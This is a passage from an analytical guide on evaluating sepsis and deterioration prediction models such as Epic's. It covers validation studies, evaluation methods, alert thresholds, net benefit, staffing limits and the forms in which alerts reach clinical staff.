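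The hospital should check calibration as well as the AUROC, sensitivity and PPV. To do this, it sorts the scores into bands and compares the predicted risk in each band with the share of patients who had the event. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model and the Deterioration Index give scores that are not probabilities, but the hospital can still use the bands to find what share of its patients with a score around 30 had the event.

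Median lead time is easy to misread because it covers only the patients whom the model flagged. If a model flags 60% of sepsis patients with a median lead time of two hours, only about 30% of all sepsis patients have an alert at least two hours ahead. A hospital that needs 90 minutes to act on an alert should therefore report the share of all sepsis patients who had an alert at least 90 minutes before clinicians started treatment.

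### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, often without testing it themselves. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

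At a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Most of the 843 patients had received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one who might have benefited.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes largely from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the differences in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's criteria for tracking sepsis. It also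 accepted billing codes, but only if the patient's record showed signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The team excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. That is fair, but a hospital buys an alert to find septic patients before clinicians do, and the Michigan figure comes closer to measuring how well the alert does this.

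*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the study on other grounds. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before launch. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUROC would have been the same. The chosen threshold was also within Epic's recommended range.

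Epic also argued, more convincingly, that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Assessing 38 patients to help one could be worthwhile if each assessment takes a nurse two minutes, but probably not if each requires blood tests and a doctor's visit. The study could not show how many of the 183 would have done better with an alert.

Later tests of version 1 gave similar results on average but varied widely between hospitals. Patel and colleagues calculated their pooled AUROC of 0.65 from eleven sets of results in three studies. Nine came from hospitals in a single network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. The other two both came from the University of Michigan and covered overlapping dates, so the pooled figure counts some patients twice. Because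 the results varied so much, a hospital can't assume that its own AUROC would be close to 0.65.

The gap between Epic's figures and outside tests varies by model. For the end-of-life index, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.76, compared with an average of 0.89 in Epic's figures. For the Deterioration Index, the two were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that another vendor's model was less accurate at two children's emergency departments than the vendor had reported, taking into account the threshold and the timing of alerts in practice.

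In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis by saying that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. The spokesperson added that researchers had since validated the current sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own data, at four health systems. The first point is correct for sepsis, since all eleven sets of results were for version 1, but the study of the four health systems only partly supports the second.

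### Version 2 at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. All four health systems had trained version 2 on their own past patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
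|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after these exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC, judged once per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

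These results are much better than Michigan's with version 1. The researchers also kept version 1 running in the background and compared the two models on the same patients. Version 2 was better at every site, but the hospital made about as much difference as the model. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and at its best site it ranked patients slightly better than version 2 did at Michigan.

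With the same product, a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught 60% of sepsis cases, the same share as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's patients.

The sensitivity of 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no complete blood count yet. The researchers left them out because Version 2 gives unreliable scores in that hour without a blood count, and Epic advises hospitals to ignore these scores. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If these cases count as missed, the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of the total. The same calculation gives 51% at Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. Many of the excluded patients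 were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital should know that the model can't help with them. Drawing blood sooner would reduce their number.

At Oregon, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients had their first alert more than 81 hours before sepsis onset. An alert that early is unlikely to prompt anyone to start antibiotics, and it may reflect general frailty more than early sepsis. The researchers also measured the time from the first alert to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The median was 7.1 hours at Michigan, 3.4 at Oregon, 1.4 at Emory and 3.2 at MetroHealth. These figures come from the paper's main results table, and its text gives slightly different ranges in places.

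The researchers suggest several reasons for the differences between sites. The model seems better at finding sepsis that begins before the patient reaches the hospital, and a larger share of cases began in the emergency department at Emory (71.5%) and MetroHealth (60.3%) than at Oregon (44.2%) or Michigan (38.9%). The Oregon and Michigan data came only from large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. The share of patients without an early blood count also varied. These explanations are plausible, but four sites are too few to separate their effects, since Oregon and Michigan had both the referral hospitals and the later onset.

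Another likely reason is the number of short, uncomplicated visits. Having many of them can raise the AUROC, as it did at Mass General Brigham. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 22 hours at Michigan and 30 at Oregon.

All four systems were already relying on version 1's alerts, so they switched directly to version 2 without a silent run and collected data from then on. An alert from version 2 could have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. This would make version 2 look more accurate and give it an advantage over version 1, whose scores nobody saw after the switch. The researchers found that the rate of sepsis did not change when the systems switched, which makes a large effect unlikely. A smaller effect is still possible, because the total could stay the same even if different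 patients received the label.

A model from an academic hospital can sometimes rank patients well in a community setting. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the community health system Summa Health. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, a narrower range than version 2's. But the study used past records from emergency departments, where sepsis is easier to predict than on the wards, so it doesn't show how well Sepsis Watch would work for Summa's inpatients. The AUPRC was between 0.177 and 0.252, so false alarms would still be common at most thresholds.

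### Judging each stay or judging each score

The AUROCs in the table above come from encounter-level evaluation, which assesses the model once per hospital stay. But version 2 issues a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Prediction-level evaluation checks each score against whether the event follows within a set time.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same patients. The data came from a silent run of version 2 at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, covering 31,951 hospitalizations between August and October 2024. Tufts had not trained the model on its own data. The study used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

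When the researchers evaluated the model once per stay, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. They also ran a prediction-level evaluation. At every hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

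Three invented patients illustrate how the same scores can produce such different results:

- Patient A has alerts at hours 5, 30 and 55 of her stay and develops sepsis at hour 60.
- Patient B spends five hours in the emergency department, has no alerts and goes home.
- Patient C stays for six days, has four alerts and never develops sepsis.

For a patient with sepsis, the encounter-level method at Tufts used the highest score from the eight hours before onset. It would count Patient A as one correct flag because of her alert at hour 55, and ignore her alerts at hours 5 and 30, which came much too early. For a patient without sepsis, the method used the highest score from the whole stay, so Patient C's four false alarms would count as one. The model flagged two patients, one of whom had sepsis, so the PPV is 50%. But the staff received seven alerts, and sepsis followed within eight hours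 of only one of them (14%).

Patient B counts as much toward the AUROC as Patient C does, even though her short visit and low scores made her easy to classify. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so more than half of the patients without sepsis had fewer than eight hours in which to produce a high score. An evaluator can make these choices only after learning who developed sepsis and when, which a nurse who receives an alert at hour 5 doesn't know.

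Encounter-level evaluation can also understate a model's performance. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested a model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis contributed scores until discharge, while those with sepsis contributed them only until onset. The extra scores gave patients without sepsis more chances of a high score by luck, which made them look riskier. When the researchers shortened these patients' records to match the time that other patients took to develop sepsis, the encounter-level AUROC rose by 0.08.

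The Tufts figure of 0.62 is also unusually low. In the study of four health systems, the prediction-level AUROC for sepsis within four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86. Local training probably explains some of the difference, and the method of calculation may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and then averaged them, so they compared each patient only with others at the same point in their stay. Pooling all the scores also gives the model credit for ranking new arrivals above patients who are nearly ready to go home, which is easier and less useful to ward staff.

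PPV was also low at the prediction level in the study of the four systems. Depending on the site, one in 21 to one in 35 scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within 12 hours. The researchers describe this as 21 to 35 alerts to manage or silence for each case. That number is approximate because a patient who stays above the threshold for three hours produces about 12 such scores. When the researchers counted sepsis at any later point in the stay, between one in eight and one in four of the scores preceded it.

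A hospital should choose the testing method that matches how it plans to use the score. If it will use the score to list patients for the day's sepsis rounds, it needs to know how many of the listed patients will develop sepsis during their stay. If each alert will bring a nurse to the bedside, it needs to know how likely a patient is to develop sepsis in the few hours after an alert.

### Muted alerts

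Most hospitals would not let the model send a new alert every 15 minutes. They mute it for a time after each alert, which changes its measured accuracy. When Tuttle and colleagues muted the model for eight hours after each alert, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

They suggest that early false alarms block later, correct ones. Suppose a patient has an alert at 1:00 a.m. and develops sepsis at 9:30. The alert counts as false because it came eight and a half hours before sepsis. Alerts are then muted until 9:00, which leaves half an hour for a useful warning. This could be common at Tufts. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores were above the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. Many patients would have been in a muted period as sepsis was developing.

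The 0.53 probably makes the system look worse than it would be in practice. If a nurse responds to the alert at 1:00 and keeps a close watch on the patient, the muting afterward does little harm. If she decides it was a false alarm and moves on, no new alert will prompt her to reconsider during the muted period. Nurses don't see the alerts in a silent run, so the hospital can't tell which of these would happen. But it can count the sepsis cases that begin during a muted period, and test shorter periods on the stored scores before it launches the model.

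Muting also does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. At the four health systems, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

### Results by patient group

A model with good overall accuracy can do badly for some groups of patients, so the hospital should break down the results by patient group before launch. The Tufts figures, with the model judged once per stay, show large differences in performance by age.

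| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% | 68% |

More than half of the sepsis cases were in patients over 69, and for them the AUROC was 0.75, well below the overall figure of 0.86. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes comparisons between older patients with sepsis and younger ones without it, which are easy to rank correctly. At the threshold of 25, the model flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. It also missed about two-thirds of the cases in patients under 34, although that estimate is rough because there were only 54 cases. A hospital could set different thresholds by age, or tell emergency department staff that a low score in a young adult is not reassuring.

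Differences by race were smaller. Sensitivity was 63% for White patients and 60% for Black patients. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged 15% of White patients and 6% of Black patients. Tuttle and colleagues describe the performance as similar. They did not break down the results by race and age together, so they can't show whether a difference in age explains the gap in false alarms. The researchers at the four health systems found that accuracy varied between groups mostly with how common sepsis was in each, with no sign of a separate effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity.

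Both audits are limited because their sepsis labels depend on a clinician having suspected infection. If doctors at a hospital are slower to suspect it in one group of patients, the model could miss some of that group's cases without its measured sensitivity falling. To check for this, the hospital would have to review the charts of patients who became seriously ill or died without a sepsis label, and compare the groups.

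## Setting the alert threshold and the number of alerts

After a silent run, a hospital can use the recorded scores and outcomes to calculate how any threshold would have performed. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but produces more false alarms. The hospital still has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more case, and estimate how many flagged patients its staff have time to assess.

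### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

Suppose that acting on a flag brings a benefit B if the patient has sepsis and a cost C if she doesn't. For a patient whose risk is r, acting is worthwhile on average when

r × B > (1 − r) × C,

or when r is higher than C / (C + B). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this cut-off, the threshold probability, which is written p below.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. In its example, 95% of patients die or suffer severe harm if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if they find and treat it, and 5% if they operate on a harmless tumor. Finding a cancer therefore lowers the risk of death or severe harm by 80 percentage points, which justifies up to 16 unnecessary operations at 5 points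 each. The threshold p is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

Hospitals rarely have figures like these for a sepsis alert, but they can ask clinicians how many false flags they would accept to catch one more case. An answer of 19 puts the threshold p at 1 in 20, or 5%, and an answer of 9 puts it at 10%. The answer depends on what staff must do about each flag. Wynants and colleagues conclude that the threshold is not part of the model, because the same model can support several decisions.

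The benefit has to be an average over all correct flags, including those that change nothing. In the earlier illustration, clinicians acted in time on only 60 of the 180 correct flags. If they had set p at 5% by assuming that every correct flag would bring earlier treatment, the true benefit would be a third of what they assumed, and the correct p would be about 14%.

If the score is a well-calibrated probability, the hospital can set the alert threshold at p. If it isn't, the hospital can use the score bands from the silent run to find the score that corresponds to a risk of p.

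### Net benefit

Net benefit combines correct and false flags into one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of false flags, and n is the number of patients. The last term converts false flags into the same unit as correct ones. For example, at p = 5%, each false flag subtracts 1/19 of a correct flag.

The example hospital, with 10,000 admissions and 300 sepsis cases a year, could keep its current threshold (A) or move to a lower one (B).

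| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Correct flags a year | 180 | 240 |
| False flags a year | 970 | 1,940 |
| PPV | 16% | 11% |
| Flagged patients a day | 3.2 | 6.0 |

At p = 5%, the net benefit of A is 0.0180 − 0.0970 × (1/19) = 0.0129, and that of B is 0.0240 − 0.1940 × (1/19) = 0.0138. B is slightly better, and the difference is equivalent to about nine more correct flags a year with no additional false ones. At p = 10%, each false flag cancels 1/9 of a correct one, and A has a much higher net benefit than B (0.0072 versus 0.0024).

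Moving from threshold A to B adds 60 correct flags and 970 false ones, or about 16 false flags for each extra case. B is therefore the better choice for a hospital that would accept more than 16 false flags per extra case, which corresponds to a p below 5.8%. The PPV of 11% at B does not show this tradeoff because it also includes the flags that A already produced, which are more accurate.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of p. The alert threshold usually changes with p, but the table below keeps A and B fixed to make them easier to compare. The table also includes the policy of flagging everyone. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

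| p | False flags acceptable per case | Threshold A | Threshold B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.0160 | 0.0200 | 0.0102 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0129 | 0.0138 | −0.0211 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0072 | 0.0024 | −0.0778 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 0.0009 | −0.0102 | −0.1412 |

The value is negative whenever the PPV is lower than p, and the hospital would then do better with no alert. If p is really 14%, because many correct flags change nothing, B does net harm and A is barely worth running.

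Net benefit treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the tenth of a shift probably does more harm than the first because it takes staff away from patients who need them.

### Youden's index

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The index is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so they would choose B regardless of what staff have to do in response to an alert.

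*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that maximizing the index implies a judgment about the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases, and that this judgment depends on how common the disease is. When p equals the share of patients with the disease, net benefit is that share multiplied by Youden's index. Maximizing the index therefore means accepting 32 false alarms per case at the example hospital, where 3% of admissions involve sepsis, and 99 at a hospital where 1% do. Clinicians have no reason to accept three times as many false alarms per case just because sepsis is rarer.

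Minimizing total errors is no better, because it treats a missed case and a false flag as equally bad. The example hospital would make 2,000 errors a year with B, 1,090 with A and 300 if it never flagged anyone.

The threshold that maximizes Youden's index can differ greatly between samples. *A three-parameter complete blood count triage tool for monocytosis* describes a model for which this threshold was a predicted risk of 0.2% in one group of patients and 2.5% in another. The paper advises against using either as a fixed threshold in clinical practice.

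### Vendor defaults and other hospitals' thresholds

A vendor's default threshold doesn't account for a hospital's staffing or for how it weighs missed cases against false alerts, and it may not give the expected sensitivity. At a score threshold of 6, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model detected 33% of sepsis cases at Michigan. At the same threshold in two county emergency departments in Houston, it detected 14.7%, with a PPV of 7.6% and a median lead time of zero minutes, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Differences in the setting and the definition of sepsis may explain part of the gap.

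Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 for version 2 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three health systems in the earlier comparison.

A threshold can fail at a second hospital even if the AUROC is the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the second hospital orders fewer lactate tests and the software fills in a normal value, which lowers every patient's score by 10 points. The order doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But a threshold of 30 flags only the patients who would have scored 40 or more at the first hospital, so it misses cases the first hospital would catch.

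The threshold can be wrong even when the scores match. If threshold A had the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital of the same size where 1% of admissions involved sepsis, it would flag 1,050 patients a year, of whom 60 would have sepsis. Staff would do nearly as much work as at the example hospital but find a third as many cases. At p = 10%, the net benefit would be negative.

### Staff capacity

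Some hospitals instead choose the threshold based on the workload it would create. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a 2021 study of alerts for palliative care, treated flagging 5% to 20% of admissions as a reasonable workload. Flagging 10% would have produced about six alerts a day.

Suppose the team at the example hospital can assess four flagged patients a day, and that patients it doesn't reach that day get no benefit from the flag. On an average day, it could see everyone flagged at threshold A but only two-thirds of those flagged at B. Threshold B is lower and flags more septic patients, but if the team saw patients in no particular order, it would reach about 160 septic patients a year with B, compared with 180 with A.

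The number of flags varies from day to day, though. If flags came at random, even A would produce more than four on about one day in five. Allowing for this, the team would reach about 159 septic patients with A and 151 with B. The team could reduce B's disadvantage by seeing the highest-scoring patients first, but only if it can compare the day's flags before responding.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, using records from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. They simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients per shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. Flagged patients had a 60% chance of prompting a check, while unflagged patients had a 10% chance, for example because a nurse asked for one.

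With capacity for 40 checks, flagging 40 patients fills the shift, with 24 checks coming from flagged patients and 16 from the other 160. Flagging fewer would leave some checks unused, and flagging more would let lower-risk patients take places from higher-risk ones. With capacity for only 20 checks, requests would fill the shift even if no patients were flagged, so a rule that set the number of flags only to fill capacity would flag nobody. In the simulation, it was better to flag the 16 patients with the highest Epic scores, even though this produced about 28 requests for 20 places, because more of the patients checked would have sepsis.

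With fixed thresholds that ignored capacity, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer septic patients in time. Version 2 of the Epic model had a higher AUROC than a model the researchers had built (0.826 versus 0.806), but the researchers' model found an average of 13% more cases when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients. It was more accurate among the highest-risk patients, the only ones a busy assistant would reach, while AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that nobody would use.

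The size of these effects is uncertain because the 10% and 60% came from a clinician's estimates, and the simulation assumed that every septic patient who was checked got timely treatment. Still, the simpler arithmetic for the example hospital also shows the risk of setting a threshold without considering how many staff are available.

A hospital can use both methods together. The costs determine the lowest threshold worth using, and limited staff may require a higher one. If p is 5% and the team can handle only A, the hospital loses the equivalent of nine correct flags a year compared with a fully staffed B. It can weigh that loss against the cost of more staff.

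### Changing the number of alerts without changing the threshold

A model that recalculates every 15 minutes could send 96 alerts a day about one patient who stays above the threshold. Limiting each patient to one alert per stay would prevent this, but a patient flagged on arrival could then deteriorate on the fourth day without another warning. Muting alerts about a patient for a set period after each one is a compromise.

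Duke University Hospital has used a deterioration model on its intermediate care units since May 2025. The system updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages a nurse on the patient response team. According to an April 2026 update from DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, so nearly two-thirds of the pages were repeats about the same stay. At the nurses' suggestion, the hospital lengthened the muting period from four hours to six and stopped sending pages about patients receiving comfort care. DIHI reported a volume of 8.7 pages a day.

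Muting alerts can hide a useful warning, as the simulated eight-hour mute at Tufts suggested. A hospital can reduce this risk by letting a much higher score override the mute, though this adds some alerts. Excluding comfort-care patients from alerts is less risky because they rarely need a rapid response visit.

#### Tiers

Tiers let a hospital match the response to the risk. The example hospital could put everyone above threshold B on a list for the charge nurse to review and page the response team only for patients above threshold A. Each day, the list would gain six patients and the team would get three pages. This makes sense if a glance at the chart is worthwhile at a risk of 5% but a visit is worthwhile only at 10%. But busy staff may stop looking at the list, and the hospital would then get only the sensitivity of threshold A.

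Ochsner Health, in Louisiana, sorted patients into four levels of sepsis risk and used interruptive alerts only for the top two (*Alert to Action*). A hospital in Wigan, England, went further to avoid false alarms. A threshold of 20 would have matched the performance of a NEWS2 score of 7, but the model's developers chose 50 for an amber alert and 80 for a red one (*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*).

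| | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Red alert | 14% | 60% |
| Amber alert | 20% | 45% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% |

These results come from three months with only 86 events. Over a longer period, the PPV of red alerts fell to 39%, still well above the 11% for NEWS2. In both periods, red alerts missed more than 85% of events, so the developers recommend using them alongside NEWS2.

#### Separate thresholds

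Wards differ in how common the event is, how well the model performs and how many staff can respond. Duke Regional Hospital planned to set its own thresholds for critical, high and medium risk, based on its nurses' workload and on how its 119 test notifications from January to March 2026 compared with actual emergencies. Separate thresholds can direct alerts to wards with time to respond. But each ward has fewer cases to base a threshold on, and a patient can lose or gain a flag just by moving to another ward.

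Hospitals can also set thresholds by patient group, such as a lower threshold for young adults, whose sepsis the model often missed at Tufts. If staff time is limited, extra alerts for one group leave less time for the others. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests plotting each option's overall net benefit against its net benefit for the worst-off group, to show decision-makers the trade-off. A single threshold maximizes net benefit if the score is a well-calibrated probability in every group and the benefits and drawbacks of responding are the same across groups.

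#### Rising scores

An alert can also depend on how much the risk score has changed, for example a rise of 15 points in six hours. This avoids repeated alerts about a patient with chronic lung disease who always breathes fast, and it can pick up a patient who is getting worse but hasn't reached the fixed threshold. But it misses a patient who arrives very ill and stays that way, and one mistyped blood pressure can set it off. Using both rules catches the very ill patient but brings back some of the repeated alerts.

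The evidence from Wigan is indirect because the model uses 12-hour trends as inputs, but its alerts still depend on the level of the score. Among alerts that preceded an event at some point in the stay, 82% of red alerts came in the 24 hours before the event, compared with 43% of NEWS2 alerts. The high red threshold may explain much of that difference, since patients tend to look sickest just before an emergency.

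### Alert volume in a pediatric intensive care unit

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia estimated alert volume before running its P-WIN model on live patients. P-WIN predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube in a pediatric intensive care unit of about 100 beds. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) simulated alerts for 6,929 admissions from 2021 and 2022 with different thresholds, scoring intervals (1, 2 or 12 hours) and muting periods (none, 12 or 24 hours). With hourly scores and a 12-hour mute, the threshold that caught 80% of events produced 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about ten per 12-hour shift across the unit.

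A paper evaluating P-WIN argues that researchers usually count the number needed to evaluate per admission rather than per alert, which understates the burden. At equal sensitivity, the unit's existing rule-based warning tool flagged 1.6 times as many admissions per true case as P-WIN but produced more than three times as many alerts per patient-day.

In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently from January to April 2026. They used the threshold that had caught 80% of events in the old data, so the sensitivity target determined the number of alerts. In a second analysis, they chose the threshold that produced as many alerts as the existing tool.

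| | Events caught 1 to 24 hours ahead | Alerts per patient-day |
|---|---|---|
| P-WIN, preset threshold | 73% | 0.21 |
| P-WIN, matched to the existing tool's volume | 61% | 0.12 |
| Existing warning tool | 39% | 0.12 |

The matched comparison is the fairer test of the model, and P-WIN still caught far more events in it. Whether to use the lower preset threshold is a separate decision. That threshold caught about 12 more of the 99 events, but by a rough count it would have sent nearly 800 more alerts over the three months, or about 65 for each extra event. A team might well accept that many alerts to catch a cardiac arrest in a child if each one meant a brief discussion, but probably not if each one required doctors to come to the bedside.

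At the preset threshold, only 4% of alerts were followed by an event 1 to 24 hours later. Tweedy and colleagues say this may be too low for an alert that interrupts staff. They are now looking for workable tiers, in which lower scores would be used in displays and team huddles and only the highest would trigger a notification.

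## Deciding who receives the score and in what form

How many alerts a hospital can tolerate depends partly on who receives them. A bedside nurse may be giving another patient medication when an alert arrives, while a nurse whose only job is to review alerts can open it immediately. The table compares five common arrangements.

| Form of delivery | Who does the first work | How fast it acts | How it tends to fail |
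|---|---|---|---|
| Column in the patient list | Whoever looks at the list | When someone next looks | Nobody looks, or each person assumes someone else has |
| Interruptive alert | Whoever opens the patient's record | When someone opens the record | Users dismiss it to get on with their work |
| Page to the bedside nurse or physician | Someone already caring for the patient | Within minutes of the score | The recipient is busy, or has stopped trusting the pages |
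| Page to the rapid response team | Critical care staff from outside the ward | Within minutes, plus the walk to the ward | False alarms take the team away from emergencies |
| Remote nurse who screens alerts | A nurse in another building, who reads the chart and calls the hospital | After a chart review and a phone call | The nurse can't see the patient and may dismiss a correct alert |

An interruptive alert is hard to miss but can appear late. In the earlier example, a page about the woman on the surgical ward would go out at 2:46 a.m., but an interruptive alert would appear only when somebody opened her record. If her nurse next opened it at 4:00, the alert would appear more than an hour after the page.

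A column in the patient list doesn't interrupt anyone, so it can show far more flags than a pager could send. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that estimates risk from how nurses chart, such as how often they record vital signs or withhold a drug. Nurses often watch a patient more closely before her vital signs become clearly abnormal, but doctors who cover several wards may not have time to read the nurses' notes. CONCERN puts a colored icon next to the patient's name, where both nurses and doctors can see it. The developers set it to mark 2% to 3% of patients red and 20% to 25% yellow. On a full 30-bed ward, that is about one red icon and six or seven yellow ones, too many to page anyone about. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a randomized trial, fewer patients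 died in the units with CONCERN, so a passive display can be useful.

Bedside nurses seem much more likely to respond to alerts when they receive few of them. Amusa and colleagues describe an alert based on the NEWS score at two Duke hospitals. It went off 175,357 times, sometimes more than 100 times in a day for one patient, and frontline nurses ignored 86% of these alerts. The COMPOSER sepsis model in San Diego also alerts nurses inside the record, but each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly and usually accepted them. The models and hospitals differed in other ways too, but a nurse can give proper attention to an alert that comes once every two or three weeks.

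A page can also bring several people to the bedside. In one surgical intensive care unit, a sepsis alert let nurses call the resident, a pharmacist and the charge nurse. Amusa and colleagues report that the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6. The study was small, and because it had no concurrent control group, other changes in the unit may explain part of the improvement.

The argument for paging the rapid response team directly is that an automatic page reaches the team even if the ward nurse is busy or doesn't recognize the problem. According to *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, rapid response systems fail mostly in monitoring patients and calling the team, which depend on individual bedside staff.

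### The same alert in two forms

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested how much the form of an alert matters when its content stays the same. They ran the trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some neurological diseases raise the risk of it.

When a patient checked in, a model used her diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics to estimate her chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. In the interruptive version, an alert window opened on the clinician's screen. In the passive version, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician hovered over them.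 Between August 2022 and February 2023, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), which involved 71 clinicians.

| | Interruptive (289 visits) | Passive (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to screen for suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians chose to screen about 11 times as often with the interruptive alert. The paper's "18-fold" figure is higher because it compares odds rather than rates. In the interruptive group, only about half of the clinicians who chose to screen documented an assessment. The rest may have asked the questions without recording the answers, or clicked just to close the window. The 22% with a documented assessment is therefore a safer estimate of the alert's effect, and it is still nearly three times the 8% that clinicians documented for similar patients a year earlier.

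The passive display did worse than the previous year, which is odd because a line of text should not discourage anyone from screening. One possible reason is that the trial seems to have counted only clinicians who responded through the alert, which would leave out any who asked about suicide without hovering over the line.

The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevent suicide attempts, and no attempts occurred in either group within 30 days. Clinicians received an average of only about four interruptive alerts each in six months. They might respond less often on a ward where several appear in every shift.

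### Risk information without a clear next step

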